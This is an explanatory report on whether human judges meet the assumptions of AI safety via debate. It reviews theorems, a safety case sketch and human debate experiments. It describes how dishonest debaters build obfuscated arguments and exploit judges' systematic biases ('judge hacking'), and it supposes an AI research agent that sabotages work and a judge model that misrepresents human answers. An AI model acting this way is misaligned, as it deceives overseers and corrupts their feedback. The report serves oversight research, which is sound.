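# Testing whether human judges meet the assumptions of debate theory

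## What debate is and why its judges need testing

AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot evaluate directly, because there is too much of it or it is too difficult. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when the people who give it have limited time and skill. Two AI systems argue over a question, a person decides which of them won, and training rewards the winner. The idea is that each debater will focus on the weakest point of the other's argument, until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check.

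Since then computer scientists have proved several theorems about when honest argument wins. The theorems cover the debaters and the rules of the debate, but they rely on assumptions about the human judge. Testing whether those assumptions are true requires experiments with people.

### A debate over a code change

Suppose an AI system has rewritten part of a bank's payment software in a 40,000-line change (all numbers in this example are illustrative). The bank wants to know whether the new code charges every customer the same amount as the old code did, but no employee has time to read the whole change. One AI system, Alice, claims that the charges are the same. A second, Bob, disputes this.

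Alice defends her claim by splitting it into ten smaller ones: currency conversion works as before, refunds work as before, a retried payment charges the customer only once, and so on. Bob picks the claim about retries. Alice splits that claim into ten more, one of which is that the program records a payment's identification number before it contacts the card network. Bob picks that one. After five rounds of splitting, they disagree only about whether one line of a particular file runs before another. A person reads twenty lines of the file and answers. If the answer goes against Alice, she loses the whole debate.

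The person here is the judge, and so is a model that imitates people's answers, which can take the person's place in training. The smaller claims are subclaims. A decomposition is a particular split of a claim into subclaims, together with a rule for combining their answers. Alice's rule is that the claim holds if all ten subclaims hold. A leaf question is one the judge answers directly, such as the question about the two lines.

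With ten subclaims at each of five steps, the full tree of argument has 100,000 leaf questions, and the debate put only one of them to the judge. A procedure called the verifier machine, or M, would also settle the matter by working through the entire tree and asking the judge at every leaf, but this would be impractical. Debate is meant as a shortcut to M's answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares debate to Go. A game of Go follows a single path through all the possible moves, yet if the players are strong, its result is evidence about which of them is better.

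### What the theorems take for granted

The proofs model the judge as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer, possibly a random one, to each question. They aim to guarantee completeness, which means that an honest debater with a true claim can win, and soundness, which means that a debater with a false claim cannot profit from it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong form of these guarantees for its own protocol. An honest Alice with a true claim wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob facing a false claim wins with overwhelming probability whatever Alice does.

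Both guarantees are only as good as the oracle's answers. Suppose programmers consistently misread one kind of unsafe retry code as safe. The proof still holds and the debate still reaches the answer M would give, but that answer is wrong because M consults the same programmers. In a forum comment, Irving divides the safety question into whether every slightly perturbed version of the full computation is safe and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. If people are systematically biased, he notes, the problem is already present in the full computation, before any training.

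According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate also models human judgment as a black box. They prove that no protocol limited to black-box queries can do asymptotically better than theirs on the problems it covers, and conclude that extending debate further requires replacing the black-box assumption. Any replacement would be a claim about the structure of people's judgments and would need evidence from people.

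### Obfuscated arguments and stability

Experiments with human debaters and human judges revealed one of the main difficulties for the theory, the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks some number X, and offers two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. The honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this toy case would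 defeat a debate, but they constructed obfuscated arguments that they could not tell from honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying.

Barnes and Christiano drew two of their honest arguments as trees, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement between the debaters at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Changing the debate rules can't settle whether people can tell 96% from near certainty, because that is a fact about people.

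Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and so does not have to name the flawed one. The protocol also assumes stability, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only a little.

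Li and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice argues that two thirds of them do. Her argument is stable because, if the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she counted in favour, so Bob can catch her with probability at least 1/4 by checking one of those at random. An argument that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim is unstable, because one misreported paper would be enough to overturn it and Bob has no better option than to check all 50.

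By this standard, Alice's defence of the payment code is fragile. Her rule requires all ten subclaims to hold at every step, so one false leaf among 100,000 defeats the claim. Bob can exploit this only if he knows where the false leaf is.

### Where the untested premise lies

In a safety case sketch written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues show how much of the argument for debate depends on its judges. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They number every claim (C), piece of evidence (E) and "defeater" (D), a doubt that would undermine the evidence if true.

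Their claim that M gives mostly true answers, even when slightly perturbed, depends on human judgment. It holds only if argument in the form of a tree is a good way of reaching the truth (C4.4), the judges' inputs are accurate (C4.5), and the perturbations make no substantial difference (C4.6).

They expect random mistakes to cancel out over the course of training, leaving systematic error, which repeats in the same direction. They split the accuracy requirement into two claims. Claim C5.1 is that the human input has bounded systematic error with respect to reality. Claim C5.2 is that the model standing in for people has bounded systematic error with respect to the human input. The main worry with C5.2 is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, which a study of people cannot rule out.

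For C5.1 the proposed evidence is empirical results such as trial debates. Buhl and colleagues attach three doubts to it:

- D6.1: it is hard to know what level of systematic error is low enough.
- D6.2: in a field like mathematics, experimenters can compare verdicts with the right answers, but good results there may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer.
- D6.3: in those other fields, experimenters can check whether verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but there may be biases nobody knows about.

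D6.2 and D6.3 together make a study hard to design, because error is easiest to measure on questions with right answers, while debate is most useful on questions without them. D6.1 is a different problem, which more participants would not solve. If a study found that judges get 3% of leaf questions wrong (an illustrative figure), the payment example's tree would contain 3,000 wrong answers. These might do no harm if they were scattered among subclaims that a majority vote combines with a wide margin. Under Alice's rule that everything must hold, one wrong answer in the wrong place is enough to do harm. Someone therefore has to specify which decompositions the debaters will use before anyone can tell whether the judges are good enough.

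Buhl and colleagues propose no type of evidence for the stability claim (C4.6). They leave its evidence box (E5.5) blank and write, "We are not yet sure how to support this claim."

The two gaps would cause different problems. In prover-estimator debate, a question without a stable decomposition gets no answer, so a lack of stability makes the method less useful but doesn't make its outputs false. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses if Bob shows that her decomposition is too sensitive, even if she is honest and her true claim does rest on 50 papers out of 99. Neither protocol has a comparable safeguard against judges who are wrong in a consistent direction, and with such judges training rewards the false answer.

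Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They confine it to AI research questions that involve no value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias there. Irving's comments give a reason for caution even there. He writes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

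Theory might reduce the need for some of this testing. In a discussion under the May 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, Irving described a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions from some distribution. A protocol could then test whether errors on an unlucky set of questions of that size would change the answer, and report uncertainty if so. He concedes that this is still a big assumption about people. A designer would need grounds for choosing both ε and the distribution.

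### Calls for experiments, and what has followed

Irving and Amanda Askell made the general case in their 2019 article "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's funding programme, takes its questions about human raters from their thinking. The questions include whether it helps to weight raters by their confidence, pool the judgements of several raters, let them discuss a case first, or give them more time.

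The same agenda calls for people to act out the protocols where language models are not yet capable enough. It describes prover-estimator debate as untested and calls for trials with human participants. It also calls for a replication of the benefit from cross-examination, a rule under which a debater may question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know which branch the debate has followed. Human debaters can only approximate this, because a person can't be copied. The only entry under new questions on which the Institute knows of no prior work is experiments with human subjects on how small perturbations affect scalable oversight protocols in practice. Such experiments would provide the evidence missing from box E5.5. The Alignment Team's agenda has a similar item covering both human and AI subjects, and another on designing the process by which people rule on subclaims.

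Irving has also complained that the scalable oversight experiments since the original paper have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments.

New experiments on human judges have appeared since these calls. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from human judges and found that reading a debate made them more accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which 369 participants read a debate over who committed a crime, chose a side, and then answered questions about bias. In both experiments, people judged a whole debate rather than answering one narrow leaf question at the end of a long chain of splits. Each participant in the study by Carro and colleagues also saw only one debate, so the study cannot measure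 how often the same judge would change a verdict if the wording changed, or if nothing changed. These studies bear on C5.1 but provide little of the evidence missing for C4.6.

In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues also cite, Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They call for research on "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit the judge's biases.

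Some related research has been funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its programme, the Alignment Project. Cognitive science is among the funded fields, but the three projects described in the announcement concern an AI system designed to be safe by construction, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. The other 57 may include a study of debate judges. The Institute promised another round for the summer, but by August 2026 its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the Institute still expected to run other academic grants.

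Some of the people behind the calls have moved to a new nonprofit research organisation, which Irving announced in June 2026 as Sequent and which is now named Resolution. Its founding team includes Jacob Pfau, so two of the safety case sketch's four authors are there. Resolution lists theory and experiments on debate among its interests, but its launch post mentions no study of human judges. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives a base of $108 million, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere, which could in principle pay for experiments with human judges.

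## Turning the proofs' assumptions into measurable quantities

Doubt D6.1 in the safety case sketch is that it is hard to know how low the judges' systematic error needs to be. The proofs partly answer this, because each relies on a condition that keeps small errors small. But the conditions describe oracles and machines rather than human judges, so anyone designing an experiment first has to work out which quantity each condition limits, and whether that quantity is a property of people, of arguments, or of both.

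### What the proofs count as a right answer

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. When the verifier machine M queries their oracle O with a question z, O returns yes with a probability that depends only on z, independently of every other call. They define the answer to an input x as yes if M^O (M with this oracle) accepts x with probability above 2/3, and as no if that probability is below 1/3.

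The right answer is therefore whatever M would conclude with these particular judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a study has such a flaw is a question for O. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

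Alice's 3/4 would be correct even if the study were sound and three quarters of the raters misunderstood statistics in the same way. A debater who reported a low probability would lose, and the debate would certify a meta-analysis that wrongly omits a sound study. The paper leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. The theorem doesn't depend on how well the judges' answers match reality, so an experimenter has to measure that separately.

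### The K-Lipschitz condition

Definition 6.1 of doubly-efficient debate limits how much a change in the judges can change M's conclusion. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here "sup" means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound), over all inputs x on the left and all questions z on the right. The inequality means that M's chance of accepting any input differs between two sets of judges by less than K times the largest difference in their yes rates on any single question.

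Suppose M sends the judges eleven questions and they answer yes to all of them with certainty. If M accepts only when all eleven answers are yes, K is 11, because a tiny drop in the probability of each yes lowers the probability that M accepts by eleven times as much. If M accepts when a majority of the answers are yes, K is about 1.3. For the payment code, where all 100,000 leaf questions must be answered correctly, K is 100,000.

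K comes from the structure of the argument, so a designer can calculate or simulate it without recruiting anyone. Experiments with people measure the other factor, for example the largest gap in yes rates between two groups of programmers or between two wordings of a question. If that gap is 5 percentage points (an illustrative figure), M's conclusion can move by at most about 6.5 points under the majority rule, but by as much as 55 under the rule that everything must hold. The average gap can't replace the largest one, because judges who are steady on most questions and erratic on a few may still violate the bound a designer has assumed.

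Theorem 6.2 of the same paper gives a protocol for any K-Lipschitz M. Alice works through M one step at a time and states the probability that the next answer is yes. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the debate continues with, so neither debater controls it. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judges answer that question many times. Alice loses if the fraction of yes answers differs from the probability she stated by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150K, rounded up. If Bob never stops the debate, it ends with the final answer of Alice's run through M.

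Under the theorem, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and she plays honestly, and at most 2/5 if her claim is false and Bob plays honestly. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens this gap.

The proof uses the Lipschitz condition for both completeness and soundness. A dishonest Alice can shade every probability a little without much risk of losing a check, and the condition limits how much those small shifts can change M's chance of accepting. For a false claim, the proof adds M's own chance of accepting (at most 1/3), K/d for the shading (at most 1/150), and 3/50 for other errors, which gives a total of at most 2/5. If a designer sets d for K = 1 but the argument's real K is above 16, the sum exceeds 1/2 and the guarantee against false claims no longer holds.

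### Why one question needs 20 million answers

When Bob stops the debate, the protocol requires r = 192d² log 100 judgments of the disputed question. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million. The judgments must also be independent, so researchers can't ask the same few people repeatedly, because people remember their earlier answers.

The number is so large because the proof allows errors in the judges' probabilities to move the conclusion by no more than 1/150. With K = 1, each stated probability can be off by at most 1/150. The pass mark for Alice's number is a quarter of that, 1/600, and to apply it reliably the protocol needs an estimate of the judges' yes rate that is accurate to within 1/1200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Sampling error shrinks with the square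 root of the sample size, so a margin of 1/1200 takes roughly 1,400 times as many people, or 1.4 million.

Most of the remaining difference comes from a loose inequality in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same 98% reliability with about 3.3 million judgments. A designer could also accept weaker guarantees. With d = 10 instead of 150, the sample falls to about 15,000 judgments. By the proof's arithmetic, an honest Alice's chance of winning is still above 54% and a dishonest Alice's is below 50%, but telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one then takes many more debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not optimise the constants. They also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version.

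The number of judgments grows in proportion to K² whatever constants are chosen, so an argument with K = 10 needs a hundred times as many as one with K = 1. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of M's running time, and the payment argument's K value is far outside that range.

A model that imitates people could supply 20 million answers cheaply, but an experimenter would need millions of human answers to a given question to confirm that the model matches people on it to within 1/1200. Alice, the honest debater, must likewise predict the human yes rate to within 1/1200 at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

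### Stability in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate the corresponding condition, stability, applies to each step of the argument separately. Let M_D be the rule that combines the subclaims' answers at one step, and let p_i be the true probability that subclaim i holds, given the answers to the subclaims before it. Under Definition 5.3, the step is (ε,ρ)-stable if every alternative set of probabilities p′_i that stays within ε of the true ones satisfies

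|P[M_D = 1 under p] − P[M_D = 1 under p′]| < ρε

If every subclaim's probability is off by less than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by less than ρ times ε. Since ρ is below 1, each step has to shrink errors.

With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 1/2, the conclusion's probability may move by at most 0.025. Suppose the conclusion rests on eleven true subclaims, and the probability of each shifts from 1 to 0.95, the edge of the permitted range. If all eleven must hold, the conclusion's probability falls to 0.95^11, or about 0.57, a drop of 0.43 and seventeen times the allowed movement. Under a majority rule, the conclusion fails only if at least six subclaims fail, which has a probability of about 0.000006.

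*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains why an honest prover needs this. Suppose the claim is true and a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of 0.57. If the prover's eleven subclaims must all hold, the estimator can give each of them 0.95. Those estimates are consistent with 0.57, and each is off by at most 0.05, so the prover gains little by challenging any of them. Under the majority rule, 0.95 for each subclaim implies near certainty for the claim. That contradicts the estimator's 0.57, and the prover earns a reward for pointing out the direction of the error.

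The main theorem (Theorem 6.1) assumes stability, with ρ = 1/2, only for completeness. If the decomposition is stable and the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least (1−ε)/n whatever the estimator does, where n is the length of the question in bits. The soundness result is that, against any prover, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold the prover's average reward to at most P/n + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin. A second theorem guarantees that the strategies trained debaters should settle on give correct answers with probability above 1 − 4ε, which is only 80% at ε = 0.05.

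Stability is a property of the decomposition, so better judges won't make an unstable rule stable. Once the combining rule is explicit, anyone can calculate whether a step is stable. No study of judges can test whether the prover has the correct answers to its subclaims, because that depends on the AI system.

People matter to stability in two ways. First, if the probabilities they assign to subclaims are typically off by 0.1, an argument's stability to shifts of 0.05 provides little assurance. Second, in a debate written in prose, the judge may decide informally how the subclaims bear on the conclusion, which makes the judge part of M_D. An experimenter can then test stability by telling some judges that each subclaim has a probability of 0.95, telling others that each is certain, and comparing their confidence in the conclusion. Scientists do something similar when they repeat a meta-analysis,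 leaving out a different study each time.

Many ordinary arguments fail the condition. A commenter under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving observed that it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Even an argument with a single subclaim that fully determines the conclusion fails, because a shift of almost 0.05 in the subclaim carries over in full to the conclusion, and the limit is 0.025. Another commenter gave the example of asking whether the largest human is male. The answer changes almost discontinuously as the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman crosses 50%.

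Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes found the underlying paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading and believed it would change in a second version. Changing the title would not remove the need for stability.

### Independent supporting evidence

Redundant evidence can make a fragile argument stable. The condition for this, Definition 8.1, involves a true oracle O*, which always answers correctly, and a random fallible oracle O. Suppose that each leaf question u has s backup questions v_1, …, v_s, whose answers also bear on u. The argument is s-supported if every backup question satisfies

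P[O(v_j) = O*(u) | the answers to the other backup questions] ≥ 1 − ε/(4n)

Each backup question almost certainly gives the true answer to u, regardless of how the others came out. In the payment example, one leaf question is whether the program records a payment's identification number before it contacts the card network. A person could answer it by reading the code, looking at the log of a test run, or checking the result of a test that passes only if the order is right.

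Theorem 8.3 uses majority votes to turn such evidence into a stable decomposition. Suppose each of the eleven subclaims above depends on a majority of five independent pieces of evidence, and the probability of each piece drops to 0.95. The conclusion still requires all eleven subclaims to hold, but its probability now falls by about 0.013, within the allowance of 0.025.

The construction repeats the vote at every level of the tree, so with five votes at each of the payment argument's five levels, each leaf question needs 5^5, or 3,125, independent backup questions. A debate would put only one of them to the judge, but all of them have to exist. For a question 1,000 bits long and ε = 0.05, the construction also requires that each backup question mislead at most once in 80,000 cases. An accuracy of 2/3 would be enough, and far easier to verify in an experiment, if the number of backup questions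 were multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n/ε.

Independence is the hard condition to replace. Stability does not cover shared mistakes, because its definition requires every true subclaim's probability to stay above 0.95 whatever the earlier answers were. But if five pieces of evidence have just failed for a common reason, the sixth will probably fail too. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum note that its author says no specialist has checked, describes the extreme case. If a single shared blind spot causes all the errors, a majority vote fails exactly as often as one piece of evidence, however many votes there are.

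A designer cannot establish independence by calling the oracle without also knowing where the evidence came from. Experiments can look for failures of independence by measuring how often judges who get one backup question about a leaf wrong also get another wrong about the same leaf.

In the proofs, s-supportedness serves completeness by supplying the stable decomposition that an honest prover needs, but in practice it also affects safety. Theorem 8.3 replaces the original argument with a new one built from backup questions, and the soundness guarantee applies to the new argument's answer. If the evidence is not independent, the new answer may differ from the original, and the debate would still certify the new one.

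S-supportedness is also the only one of these conditions that distinguishes the truth, O*, from what people say. It assumes there is no systematic error, so a study that finds shared errors among judges is direct evidence against it.

### The share of questions that judges get wrong

Irving's weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, has a formal version called Claim G:

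P[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

Irving writes H for the human oracle and μ for a distribution of questions. Neither Theorem 6.1 nor Theorem 6.2 uses the claim. In the error-tolerant protocols Irving has in mind, the claim would support soundness, but the protocols would fail to establish some true claims because no argument for them survives that many errors.

Because people disagree, an experimenter measuring ε has to decide what it means for H to be wrong. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of erring on any question (all numbers here are illustrative), a large panel's majority will be right almost every time. If judges instead agree on everything and are all wrong on 3% of questions, each judge errs a tenth as often, but enlarging the panel won't correct any of the errors. Systematic error can be measured as the share of questions on which a large panel's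 majority contradicts the reference answer, which is the answer the experimenter treats as correct.

The choice of μ matters as much. It could be the natural distribution, which is the mix of questions people ordinarily answer, or the induced distribution, which is the mix that trained debaters send to the judge. If programmers misread only one kind of retry code, and that kind makes up 1% of their usual work, they are right 99% of the time on the natural distribution. A debater who steers every debate towards that kind of code could make them wrong every time. An experimenter can sample the induced distribution by running trained debaters, but the natural distribution may be unknown.

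A reader asked Irving how anyone could verify ε when many questions have no known answer. He replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing the judges with such teams gives some information about ε if μ is known. He also suggested, without enthusiasm, raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it slightly. This method measures how much error useful arguments can tolerate, and judges may make more errors than that.

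### What a protocol with one prover still assumes

A protocol without a second debater still needs such assumptions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two AI systems with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. In the simplest of their protocols, a single prover commits cryptographically to a full list of the judge's answers in a run of M and proves that M accepts given those answers. A checker then puts a random selection of the questions to the judge. They model the judge as an oracle, a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, and take its answers as the truth. A judge's systematic errors would therefore distort the outcome of this protocol just as they would distort the outcome of a debate.

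They require ε-robustness (Definition 3.3) in place of the second debater, meaning that M's conclusion stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The checker tests 2/ε answers. If the prover has falsified more than a fraction ε of the answers, the probability that all the tested ones are genuine is at most 1/e², or about 14%. If the prover has falsified no more than that, M's conclusion doesn't change. They therefore use robustness for soundness, whereas prover-estimator debate uses stability for completeness.

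For ε = 0.05, the checker needs only 40 answers, compared with millions in doubly-efficient debate, partly because a fixed oracle has no yes rate to estimate. But the payment argument fails if even one leaf answer is wrong, so its ε would have to be below 1 in 100,000. The checker would then need more than 200,000 answers, twice as many as the whole tree contains.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every single answer would mean little. However, if a designer relies on robustness to handle both judges' mistakes and the prover's false answers, the task must tolerate the two combined. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this works only if the errors are not shared across phrasings or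 people. They leave it to future work to determine which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

Their alternative is an oracle that behaves like a low-degree polynomial, which has enough algebraic structure that one query is sufficient. They suggest a database as an example. There is no evident reason to expect human judgment to have this structure.

### The tests

In the table below, ε is a shift in probability for stability, a fraction of questions for Claim G, and a fraction of the answers in one run of M for robustness. A result for one does not apply to the others.

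| Assumption and what it serves | Quantity to measure | Test | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz condition: completeness and soundness in doubly-efficient debate | K, for the argument; the largest difference in yes rates on any question, for the judges | Calculate or simulate the conclusion after shifting the answers' probabilities; put the same questions to different groups and in different wordings | Small misstatements add up, so Alice can win with a false claim or lose with a true one |
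| (ε,ρ)-stability: completeness in prover-estimator debate | Change in the conclusion's probability when each subclaim's probability shifts by up to ε | Calculate it from the combining rule; if a person does the combining, vary the stated probabilities and record the person's confidence in the conclusion | An honest prover has no assured reward, and true claims may go unanswered |
| s-supportedness: completeness in prover-estimator debate, and trust in the rebuilt argument | Error rate on one piece of evidence, given errors on the others | Give judges several pieces of evidence on questions with known answers, and compare joint errors with what independence predicts | Extra evidence adds little protection, and the rebuilt argument can reach a false answer |
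| Claim G: soundness in protocols designed to tolerate judge error | Share of questions on which a large panel's majority contradicts the reference answer | Score panels on leaf questions sampled from trained debaters | Debates certify false answers, and more judges do not help |
| ε-robustness: soundness in the single-prover protocol | Smallest share of the judge's answers whose reversal changes the conclusion | Search the argument for the most damaging set of reversals | A prover can falsify enough answers to change the conclusion and still pass the spot checks |

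## What human debate experiments have measured so far

Most debate experiments with human judges have measured how often people choose the right answer after seeing a whole debate, which is simpler than the quantities in the table above. Researchers usually compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who see only the question and the possible answers, or people in a consultancy setup, where a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenter normally has the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

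Final accuracy is relevant to claim C5.1 of the safety case sketch, that human input has bounded systematic error. But accuracy alone can't separate poor judging from poor arguments, since either can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Human debaters, 2020 to 2023

In the OpenAI experiments that Barnes and Christiano wrote up, people debated physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to block them. Some dishonest debaters avoided the weak parts of their case, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and continue the debate on one they disputed. Others made true statements that together suggested something false, so the rules let an opponent challenge the implication.

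Obfuscated arguments were the problem the researchers couldn't fix. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending a true claim or has collected many false claims to argue from.

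This work is relevant to stability because some of the honest arguments were also fragile. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscation helped the dishonest side in free-text debates, where it had easier tactics such as ambiguity and distraction. The later experiments described here all used free text, so they are poorly suited to detecting obfuscation.

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments using QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts, and found that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. One of the researchers recalls in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of New York University's debate team. The two groups' set-ups differed in several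 ways, so comparing their results doesn't show which feature made debate useful.

### AI debaters compared with consultancy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the science fiction story from the judges but used copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. Over three rounds, the debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21 for the test, which had 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts.

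Judges were wrong 12% of the time with debate and 22% of the time with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the answers were wrong 40% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. The researchers read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong verdict. In debates, the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because that debater chose quotations badly. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Some of the 12% error rate in debates therefore came from weak debating, and better debaters might reduce it.

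Khan and colleagues chose judges who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They did not use the correct answers to choose them, but their method may have favoured people who make the same mistakes.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its debaters are several generations old. Much of the later research used AI judges. Carro and colleagues summarise that research as showing that debate doesn't consistently beat direct answering when the debaters have no hidden text to draw on. Khan and colleagues had found a hint of this with an AI judge, which was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Their result with human judges may be due as much to the certified quotations as to the debate.

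*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions about which people already hold strong views. The 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, which cited reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

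Debate outperformed consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics. The paper reports the sceptics' gap with p = 0.2 in the text but p < 0.01 in a figure caption, so it is unclear whether debate helps sceptics more than consultancy does. The two groups matter for Claim G, which limits the share of questions that judges get wrong, because people who share a belief may also make the same errors.

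Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debaters had no text that only they could read, so verified quotations from such a text can't explain the gain.

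But the reported percentages correspond to 53 correct verdicts out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the difference between the two conditions, or between the 57.6% accuracy after debate and guessing (p is roughly 0.2 in each case). The significant result is the improvement over a starting accuracy below 50%.

Other results from the same experiment relate more directly to the proofs' assumptions. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups by majority vote, accuracy was 62.5%, barely above the 61.3% that the same pool of judges achieved individually. Shared errors would produce this pattern, although the sample is too small to exclude chance. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%, and letting people discuss the case before deciding did not improve accuracy.

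Carro and colleagues also had some participants read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about a related one. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as those who answered the question that had been debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so there could still be a large inconsistency. The experiment also compared different people, so it can't show whether any one judge gives compatible answers to related claims.

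### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat, because the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When a consultant in the COVID-19 study argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge ended up with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. A real AI system may be right much more often, which gives people a good reason to trust it and makes its remaining errors harder to catch.

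In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were mostly but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The half who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

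Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several wrote that they took the answer to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. This error is systematic, because a wrong answer pulls everyone who sees it in the same direction, and C5.1 is supposed to limit errors of this kind.

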